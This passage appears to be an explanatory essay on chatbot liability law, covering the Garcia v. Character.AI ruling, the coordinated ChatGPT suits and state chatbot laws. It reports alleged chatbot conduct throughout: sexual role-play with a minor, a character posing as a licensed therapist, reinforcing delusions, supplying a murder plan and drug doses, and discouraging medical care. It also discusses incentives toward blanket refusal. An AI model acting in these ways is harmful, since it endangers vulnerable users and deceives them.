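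The warning gives someone determined to die a chance to stop typing or offer a reassuring explanation. Users can also remove their contact at any time. The larger limitation is that people must set the feature up before they need it, and those who confide only in ChatGPT may have nobody to nominate. Others may choose the wrong person. A woman might name the husband she is afraid of, perhaps because he asked her to, and he would then learn that she was suicidal, though not what she had written about him.

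Adam Raine could not have used the trusted-contact feature, because it excludes minors. Teenagers have parental alerts instead, but these often failed to arrive in Common Sense Media's tests. OpenAI has not published how many adults have a trusted contact, how many alerts it has sent or how often the contact reached the user in time.

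## Lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

OpenAI introduced trusted contacts voluntarily, and courts have yet to settle what a chatbot maker must do for its users. Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot maker liable for a user's death or injury. The survey relies on federal court records and the websites of attorneys general, so it could have missed a state court decision, though such a verdict would have been widely reported. Judges have mostly ruled on which claims may proceed, and those claims apply law developed for products such as cars and ladders to chatbot conversations.

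### How the legal theories apply to a conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old gives a false age when he signs up for a general-purpose chatbot, then has a romantic role-play with it every night for three months. He begins to write that he sees no point in living. The chatbot gives him a helpline number twice, but otherwise stays in character and tells him that nobody else understands him. He dies by suicide, and his parents find the chats. They could sue on several grounds.

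| Theory | What the parents must show | How it applies here |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the death | The role-play continued after he wrote about dying, and nothing tested the age he gave |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger, and a warning would have changed what happened | The parents thought he was doing homework and would have stopped him |
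| Negligence | The company owed him reasonable care, fell short of it and so caused the death | It released the role-play feature without testing long conversations |
| Wrongful death | Another wrong, such as negligence, caused the death | The parents claim for their own loss |
| Deceptive trade practices | The company misled consumers and harmed them by doing so | It advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers |

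A design-defect claim usually involves strict liability, so the parents don't have to prove the company was careless. Courts in many states weigh the danger of a design against its usefulness and ask whether a safer one was feasible. The safer design here might be a classifier that stops the role-play once a user mentions suicide. The company could argue in its defence that such a classifier would over-refuse, also interrupting adults who are writing dark fiction.

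Another difficulty is that a family can't point to the line of code behind a dangerous reply. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a generative model chooses certain words. The family may not need to identify the code, however, because an expert could run the same conversations with and without the classifier and compare how often the replies were dangerous.

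### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the companion chatbot Character.AI. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to her complaint, he became addicted to the app, some characters had sexual conversations with him, and one presented itself as a licensed therapist. His parents took him to a real therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024.

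Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost all the claims proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish that the app harmed Sewell.

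Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would defeat the product-liability claims. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. In an earlier case, a mother could not bring a product claim over a video game that she said had inspired her son's killer. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff alleged that it had distracted a driver. Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, ruling that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from the ideas expressed in it.

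Garcia alleged problems with both the app's design and its content. She said the design lacked an age check and a way to report problems, used human mannerisms, and left users unable to exclude indecent content. Her allegations about content concerned the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

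The law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is fair for sycophancy, which consists entirely of words, but not for a missing age check, which is a flaw whatever the characters write. One possible test is whether the flaw appears across many subjects. If a chatbot agrees with users about their diets, bosses and delusions, that looks more like a design choice than the expression of an idea.

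Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the government from requiring one. The Supreme Court weakened this argument a month after Conway's order, when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

Other judges may rule differently. Sanchez (2026), in *Are Apps Products?*, finds that trial courts have answered that question inconsistently without guidance from higher courts. In the social media addiction cases, a federal court in California examined each function of an app instead of classifying the whole app. That approach would suit a general-purpose chatbot, whose memory feature may work like a product even if its answer to a history question doesn't.

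### What the order says about care, warnings and deception

Conway's reasoning on negligence could matter to OpenAI too. She noted that Garcia had cited no authority for the idea that Character.AI took charge of Sewell as a hospital takes charge of a patient. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Conway held that Character.AI had created such a risk by releasing its app. A court that followed this reasoning wouldn't need to decide whether a chatbot resembles a therapist, a comparison OpenAI disputes in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

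On the warning claim, the defendants objected that Garcia had not shown that she usually read warnings or restricted her son's access to technology. Conway replied that Garcia didn't have to show this at that stage and only needed to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of the danger. At a trial, a jury could have considered whether she would have seen a warning shown to her son.

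The deception claim survived because Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. The therapist character gave the claim weaker support because Garcia had not specifically alleged that Sewell thought it was licensed. A user who relied on a chatbot therapist's supposed qualifications might therefore have a stronger claim against the company.

One of Garcia's claims bears directly on sexual chat. A Florida law makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity live online for someone the sender should know is under 16, and Garcia argued that breaking it was automatically negligent. Conway let the claim proceed, mainly because neither side had properly argued whether written role-play counts as simulated sex. If it does, a provider that fails to detect a 14-year-old in an erotic chat could face more than an ordinary negligence claim.

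Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was directed at Sewell while his mother was absent.

She did let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the model and supplied computing services that Character.AI needed to run. Google strongly disagreed and told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), that it had not designed or managed the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, called the ruling on Google historic but acknowledged that the court "did not pick winners or losers".

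### Whether chatbot output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. In its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts have often dismissed lawsuits that blame a book, film or game for a death, including a child's.

A chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, but Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a court had once let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

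Conway objected that the company had compared chatbots with video games without explaining why the comparison held. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway asked whether words that a language model puts together express anything in that sense. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about hateful posts to an AI.

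Goldman considers this plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech and the only real question is whose. The free-speech organisation FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an immediate appeal, so no higher court reviewed the analysis.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) covers the dispute over whether chatbot output counts as speech. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that if it doesn't, a government could dictate what chatbots write about gender or marriage. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution points out that great literature is often emotionally manipulative and that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide. Bergman answers that a chatbot produces statistical correlations and isn't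 meant to communicate anybody's thoughts.

Branum's warning is a good reason to treat chatbot output as speech in general. That alone would not protect the companies because, as the law professor Mary Anne Franks points out, some speech is unprotected and some states make it a crime to tell a person to kill themselves. Volokh's comparison is also limited, because Shakespeare wrote the same lines for every audience, while a chatbot writes to one person who may just have told it that he wants to die. A court could protect the chatbot's fiction and opinions and still hold its maker responsible for encouraging an identifiable user's suicide.

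### Section 230, broken terms and causation

Section 230 protects an online service from liability for content that somebody else supplied, such as a dangerous lie that a user posts on a forum. The law fits chatbots less well because the company's own model writes the reply, and a company isn't protected for content it helped to create. A chatbot maker would have a better argument for protection if its model had only repeated a web page. As of October 2025, chatbot makers had not invoked Section 230 in the lawsuits over teenagers, according to Bloomberg Government. Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over design features instead of content, as in social media cases.

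OpenAI's defense in the Raine case relies partly on its usage policies. In product liability law, misuse usually defeats a claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so it would struggle to call such conversations unforeseeable. Terms of use are an even weaker defense against a child, who can generally cancel a contract. Garcia formally disowned any agreement her son had made.

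Causation is probably harder for families to prove. Suppose a study found that heavy chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by 50 per cent. Of every 150 suicides among heavy users, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one would be

50 / 150 ≈ 33%.

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. To prove causation with statistics alone, a family would need evidence that the chatbot more than doubled the risk of harm, and no study has measured this.

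Families therefore rely on the chat logs. The logs may show that the user was hesitating and a reply pushed them towards suicide, or that the user had already decided to end their life and ignored repeated advice to get help. In California, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause.

### Character.AI's settlement and bankruptcy

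No jury heard Garcia's case. The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle. On 15 October, Garcia dismissed the case with prejudice, so she cannot bring the same claims again. According to Moen, most of the other families' lawsuits against the company ended in the same global settlement, which a California probate court approved in July. The terms are not in the court record. The families avoided years of litigation and the risk of losing, but the settlement did not establish whether the app had caused any of the deaths.

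Character Technologies had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy three days earlier, on 12 October, to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing listed high costs first, followed by "potential litigation related liabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits seem to have contributed to the bankruptcy but were not the whole cause.

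On 2 December the company announced the results of an auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had bid more than $32 million for the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, and Disney had bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company expects the platform to keep running under its new owner.

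The bids total more than $52 million, while the company owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Both figures are minimums, so they don't show whether creditors will be paid in full. Anyone who now makes a claim over past harm may have to compete with those creditors. Plaintiffs can recover little from a small company if it runs out of money first, which helps explain why Garcia's claims against Google mattered.

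### The California cases against OpenAI

Many of the claims against OpenAI are in one California proceeding. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination of 12 lawsuits from four counties, including the Raines' (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The state's Judicial Council then assigned them to San Francisco as JCCP 5431, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. One judge can now decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, while each plaintiff keeps a separate case.

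Seven groups of plaintiffs had requested coordination. Four were suing over a death and three over psychological harm to a living user. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy's order paused disputes over whether the complaints were legally adequate until a coordination judge took over. A delay would probably hurt the Raines most, since they had sued before the others.

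The plaintiffs who requested coordination allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users psychologically dependent. They blame its long-term memory, humanlike manner, sycophancy, insistence on continuing conversations and constant availability. A filter that blocked erotica or talk of suicide would leave these features in place. The lawyers describe the alleged harm mainly in terms of how ChatGPT works, which fits Conway's distinction well. OpenAI, like Character Technologies, rejects the label and calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings.

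Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits on 16 October and expected them to join the coordinated cases. In one, the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering, and says he had no history of mental illness. If the allegation is accurate, a classifier that looks for explicit statements about suicide might have detected very little until late. The plaintiffs in the other two cases survived and allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis.

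### The Soelberg deaths

One of the 12 California cases has a counterpart in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The executor of Adams's estate, First County Bank, sued in state court in December 2025. Later that month, Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court. Both suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that people around him, including his mother, were plotting against him.

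In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the state one. Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He found substantial doubt that the state case would settle the federal one. Deciding whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused a suicide wouldn't necessarily decide whether it did so in a way that caused a killing. OpenAI might also have known of one danger and not the other, which would affect the warnings it should have given.

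Seeborg allowed both cases to continue without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective, so they could produce different answers about the same conversations.

The warning claim is unusually difficult for Adams's estate because a notice inside ChatGPT would have reached her son, not her, and he might have dismissed it as part of the plot. A design-defect claim suits the estate better because it can protect bystanders as well as users. The estate would have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that stopped ChatGPT from agreeing that a named relative was an enemy.

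A newer lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and then gave her a plan for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Banning chatbots from calling partners abusive would fail real victims, but refusing to help plan violence would not harm them.

### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits in their own courts, and Iowa also sued.

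The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, coaches people to harm themselves or others, and appears compassionate while preying on vulnerable users. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. Some states also complain about AI agents that hacked into other companies, which has little to do with intimate conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the common theme is deception. The states say OpenAI led people to think it tested ChatGPT adequately while it undermined safety for profit.

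This theory avoids some of the families' problems. A state that sues over a misleading statement about safety generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The suit also challenges what OpenAI told customers, so the company gains less from arguing that the chatbot's replies are protected speech. Consumer-protection laws commonly let a state seek a penalty for each violation and a court order to change the company's practices. Such an order could affect far more users than one family's damages would, but penalties usually go to the state rather than the people who were hurt.

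OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. According to Levy, the company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

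An average says little about the teenagers the states are worried about. If 2 per cent spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would be

0.02 × 300 + 0.98 × 9 ≈ 14.8 minutes.

OpenAI's statement would then be true even though one teenager in 50 was using ChatGPT for five hours a day. (The split is invented.)

OpenAI's argument about timing is stronger, because the states' allegations may all concern events before it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The states reply that the current version may be no safer, and Common Sense Media's tests partly support them. An improvement would not excuse earlier deception, but it could make a court order less necessary. OpenAI also wants rules for the whole industry instead of "just one company". That is reasonable as policy, but other companies' conduct is a poor defence to a claim that OpenAI misled its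 own customers.

### How changing a filter affects liability

When a company loosens a filter, it leaves a dated record that plaintiffs can use. The Raines cite OpenAI's rule changes of May 2024 and February 2025 as evidence that it deliberately weakened its safeguards. The changes don't prove carelessness, since OpenAI had clinical reasons to stop refusing all talk of suicide. But those reasons will be more convincing if the company wrote them down and tested the changes beforehand. A document that mentions only user engagement would badly hurt its defense.

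An internal warning can be more damaging than the rule itself. In *Garcia*, the complaint cited Google employees' research into the dangers of its language models, including a concern that users would read too much meaning into the text. Conway held that such allegations, if true, could support the inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman objects that later corrections might have dealt with the concern. The case settled, so Google never had to prove this, but a company is in a stronger position if it can show what it did about a warning.

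This might tempt companies to stop looking for problems, but doing so would give them limited protection, because negligence and failure-to-warn claims also cover dangers that a company should have known about. Measuring a risk can still create evidence against the company. While developing adult mode, OpenAI learned that its age-prediction system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. If OpenAI had launched erotic chat with that error rate, lawyers for a child who got through could have argued that the company knowingly accepted the risk.

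A flag on a particular user, such as the 377 alleged in the Raine case, is more specific than a general warning, but jurors can easily misjudge how reliable it is. In the earlier example of a sensitive self-harm classifier, only one flag in 43 was correct. A jury would see the flagged user who died but not the 42 false alarms. The fairer test is whether the company responded sensibly to a flag of that reliability, for instance by offering a helpline at a low score and having a person review repeated high scores.

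If a company tightens a chatbot's filter after a death, American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use the change to prove that the company was careless before, since that would discourage safety improvements. But a plaintiff can often use the change if the company claims that a safer design was impossible, and California's Supreme Court has refused to apply the state's version of this rule to strict product liability. OpenAI's finding that its October 2025 model gave 52 per cent fewer bad answers about self-harm than GPT-4o might therefore help a family show that a safer design was feasible, though it would not show that the design was feasible when the person died.

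The rule also covers only changes made after the harm. The two changes the Raines complain about came before Adam's death, so the rule would not exclude evidence of them.

Liability also pushes companies towards refusing too much. A dangerous reply leaves a transcript that a family can take to a lawyer. If a chatbot refuses to talk to a suicidal person who then tells nobody, the transcript shows only a refusal, and it would be very hard to prove that a better answer would have saved them. A company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits might therefore refuse to discuss suicide at all, even if that left more people without help. When courts decide whether a stricter filter would have been safer, they could reduce this incentive by considering the people it would turn away.

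## Illinois, California and other laws on chatbots

Legislatures can set rules for chatbots before anyone is harmed, whereas courts usually consider them afterward. In 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy not conducted by a licensed professional, while California allowed companion chatbots but required their operators to take precautions. Neither state wrote its law mainly for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the effect on them depends on the definitions in each law.

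### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy means services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The act does not itself give users a right to sue.

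A product sold as an AI therapist clearly breaks this rule. ChatGPT probably does not, because OpenAI offers it for any task and does not market it as therapy. But a regulator could argue that ChatGPT's responses to people in distress are a service provided to improve mental health, because "improve" is a broad word and OpenAI worked with mental-health experts on those responses. A conversation also may not count as self-help "materials", a term that fits a workbook better.

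The act is stricter with therapists than with software companies. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but may not let it engage in any form of "therapeutic communication" with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". An Illinois clinic therefore couldn't offer patients waiting for treatment a chatbot supplemented by regular phone calls from a nurse, or use a classifier to detect that a patient had become suicidal between sessions. The act has no exception for research or for the kind of close supervision used in the Therabot trial.

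Slingshot AI withdrew its chatbot Ash from Illinois after the act passed. The company told users there that the law had banned apps like Ash and left the chatbots it was meant to regulate free to cause harm, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. Slingshot has a commercial interest, but it's right about how the definitions work. A company can reduce its legal risk by not calling its product therapy, even if people use it as therapy.

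### California sets conditions

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.

ChatGPT probably meets this definition. It remembers users, many people confide in it, and the protests over GPT-4o showed that some regard it as a companion. The test is capability rather than purpose, so ChatGPT could qualify even if OpenAI argued that it did not build it for companionship. ChatGPT is also not used *only* for productivity. Two law firms, Crowell & Moring and Bass, Berry & Sims, warned clients that the bill might cover chatbots not designed as companions.

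An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. It may not run the chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details. The operator must also tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

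Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 minimum helps people whose losses are hard to price. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret because it can rise when more users are in distress or when a classifier becomes more sensitive. It also would have included the referrals that OpenAI counted in Adam Raine's chats, but not the fact that he died.

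### Three messages to ChatGPT

Suppose one user asks ChatGPT how to stay calm at a job interview after several panic attacks. Another asks it to play a boyfriend who has missed them all day. A third writes that they have been thinking about suicide.

| Message | Illinois act | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Coping advice | Probably allowed as self-help; riskier if it becomes diagnosis or treatment | Allowed, with no special duty |
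| Romantic role-play | No rule | Allowed for adults; disclosure, breaks and some sexual limits for known minors |
| Suicidal thoughts | No duty to offer a helpline | Referral to a crisis service under a published protocol |

In Illinois, OpenAI can let ChatGPT suggest a breathing exercise, but it should not let the chatbot call itself a therapist. If the user returned weekly and ChatGPT planned treatment for panic disorder, the exchange would look much more like a service provided to treat someone. In California, OpenAI has no specific duty when a user asks for coping advice, beyond the general requirement to notify users that ChatGPT is an AI if they might mistake it for a person.

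California's SB 243 gives minors only narrow protection in role-play. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. This requirement doesn't cover a written love scene. Meta's leaked example of a chatbot embracing a high-school student and promising everlasting love would apparently have complied with this part of the law. OpenAI's rules for teenagers are much stricter.

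The Illinois act counts emotional support as therapeutic communication only in clinical or professional settings, and its restriction applies to licensed professionals. OpenAI should therefore be able to offer the suicidal user a supportive reply with a helpline number without violating the act. A cautious company might still block the subject for Illinois users, which would bring back the flat refusals of 2022.

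California requires the referral, but the law is less clear about a chatbot that sometimes fails to give it. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT for Teens gave a hotline in 77 per cent of replies to suicide and self-harm prompts. OpenAI could argue that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to follow it perfectly. A plaintiff would answer that a protocol that fails nearly a quarter of the time is not being maintained. An injured user could recover at least $10,000 for ten missed referrals if each is a separate violation, but the minimum is $1,000 if the faulty protocol counts as one violation.

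### Chatbots that pose as professionals

California also passed a law on false credentials. Unlicensed people already could not call themselves doctors or therapists, but existing law explicitly covered only misrepresentation by individuals and corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets licensing boards enforce those bans against a company whose AI uses a protected title in its advertising or replies. It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice, and makes each use of a forbidden term a separate violation.

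The Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to every state that therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. AB 489 would cover such characters because it restricts false credentials. It does not restrict advice, so it would not cover a breathing exercise suggested by ChatGPT.

That limits how much AB 489 can help with the claim reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. In an October 2026 lawsuit, the man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental-health struggles. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (July 2026) sets out how such a claim can work. It alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly discouraged a man named Scott from getting medical attention before a catastrophic medical episode, and it cites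 AB 489 and an older statute against practising medicine without a licence. Neither law expressly lets a patient sue, so the complaint relies on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence.

AB 489 took effect in January 2026, but many of the exchanges the complaint describes date from the first half of 2025, so a court may find that the law set no standard for those replies. The complaint also criticises phrases such as "I'm here for you", which a friend or volunteer could write without implying a medical licence.

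The older statute fits better, though it raises a harder question about when advice becomes medicine. California's attorney general advised in January 2025 that only human professionals can hold a medical licence there, according to Alston & Bird (2026). ChatGPT therefore can't lawfully practise medicine, but that doesn't settle whether it is practising medicine when it gives advice. A health encyclopaedia can give advice without a licence because every reader gets the same text, whereas ChatGPT can tailor its advice to one person's symptoms and drugs.

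Other lawsuits involve advice that is easier to compare with a doctor's. One suit alleges that ChatGPT recommended drug doses to a man who died of an overdose (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). In another, parents allege that it designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce her epilepsy medication, and that she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A court could treat a personal medication schedule as medicine without treating all coping advice the same way. That distinction would be sensible because a wrong dose can kill, whereas a person can stop a breathing exercise that doesn't help.

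According to the Winters complaint, OpenAI changed its policies in October 2025 to forbid users from getting personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The complaint also states that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT for medical advice each week. As in the Raine case, a rule for users protects few of them if the chatbot keeps answering.

### New York's stricter rules for minors

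California's SB 243 was the first American law on companion chatbots with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. But several of those protections apply only to users the operator *knows* are minors, which gives companies a reason not to check users' ages. California changed this in September 2026 with SB 1119, which requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

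California's 2026 legislation, also adopted that month, requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. An earlier draft of SB 243 had included audits and a ban on reward systems that foster addictive use, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed that draft, and the final version of SB 243 contained neither measure.

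New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a broader act on 28 October. From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer any of twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" to minors or to users whose age they have not checked. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. A research or productivity tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. ChatGPT probably isn't exempt, because it can discuss almost anything.

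The prohibited features include promoting suicide and describing sexually explicit conduct. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that they also include simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided the day before. ChatGPT could still give a New Yorker of unknown age coping advice and a crisis number. It would probably have to decline to role-play as the user's boyfriend, because telling the user it misses them would simulate an emotion.

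The restriction on using what a user confided earlier could conflict with safety. OpenAI's safety summaries rely on a record that a user disclosed suicidal thoughts a few days earlier. Regulators should interpret the rule so that a company can use such a disclosure to protect a child but not to keep the child talking.

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must check age in several ways, at least one of which doesn't rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy adds that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

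*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws. New York's and California's are unusually strict. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most cover only chatbots with human-like features, and the duties differ. A company could run a different version in each state, but it may find it cheaper to apply the strictest rules everywhere. New York's law would then partly determine how ChatGPT talks to a teenager in Ohio.

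### Congress and the president

Federal law could replace these state laws. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. The CHAT Act, introduced in September 2025, would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent but would block sexual content. Levy reported in late October 2026 that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

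Federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI have made limited progress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a bill to override them. The order can't repeal state laws by itself. It also said the proposed bill should not override state child-safety protections, so Congress may be less likely to override laws like New York's than rules on how adults use chatbots.

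### Rules in other countries

In Australia, a company's duty to protect children depends on what its chatbot can produce. Under industry codes that took effect for chatbots in March 2026, services that can generate pornography or material promoting self-harm must keep it from children and check users' ages where the risk is high. A company can therefore avoid some age checks by filtering more, which gives it a reason not to offer an adult mode, even to adults willing to prove their age.

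Ofcom's investigation of Grok showed that the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act does not cover many private chats. The Act requires publishers of pornography to check ages, but not for text alone, so this duty would not have applied to OpenAI's planned adult mode. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would matter more for self-harm than for erotica, because it is a crime in Britain to encourage suicide but not to write a love scene for an adult.

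The European Union's AI Act has no specific rule for romantic or therapeutic conversations. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that causes significant harm through manipulation or by exploiting a person's age or disability. A chatbot that persuaded a confused old man to visit a woman who did not exist might violate this ban, but a regulator would have to prove both the exploitation and the harm. Since August 2026 companies have also had to design chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

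China's internet regulator proposed more intervention in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. A human takeover addresses the biggest weakness of a chatbot's helpline message: nobody checks whether the user calls. But it requires enough trained staff and, unlike OpenAI's trusted contacts, gives users no choice about who reads their most private messages.

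### Whether bans cut off help

Critics of the Illinois act argue that it takes support away from people who can't get other care. The state's announcement described the law as protecting the jobs of behavioural-health providers as well as patients (Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025)), so critics can also argue that protecting jobs is a poor reason to keep help from people on waiting lists.

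Supporters reply that a bad substitute can be worse than none. Representative Barbara Hernandez compared using an AI therapist to having stomach pain diagnosed by somebody who only pretends to have medical training (Illinois House Democrats (2025)). The comparison fits a chatbot that invents a licence number better than one that openly states it is software, since users of the latter know what they are getting.

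The act also restricts access less than a ban on the whole subject would, because people in Illinois can still ask ChatGPT about panic attacks. It mainly harms supervised products. Utah took a middle course in 2025, allowing mental-health chatbots but requiring them to disclose that they are AI and restricting the sale of users' data. Given how much the Therabot trial depended on clinicians, a law that required supervision would fit the evidence better than one that rules out supervised chatbots.

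### Age checks and adults' speech

The main free-speech objection to age checks is that they burden adults seeking lawful content. About a tenth of ChatGPT's users are minors, so if New York's users are similar, about nine in ten people who start with the restricted version will be adults. Each must prove their age or accept a chatbot that can't offer an opinion. Someone asking about an affair or their sexuality may be especially reluctant to show their face or passport first. Even with a legal duty to delete the data, hackers could steal it before it is deleted.

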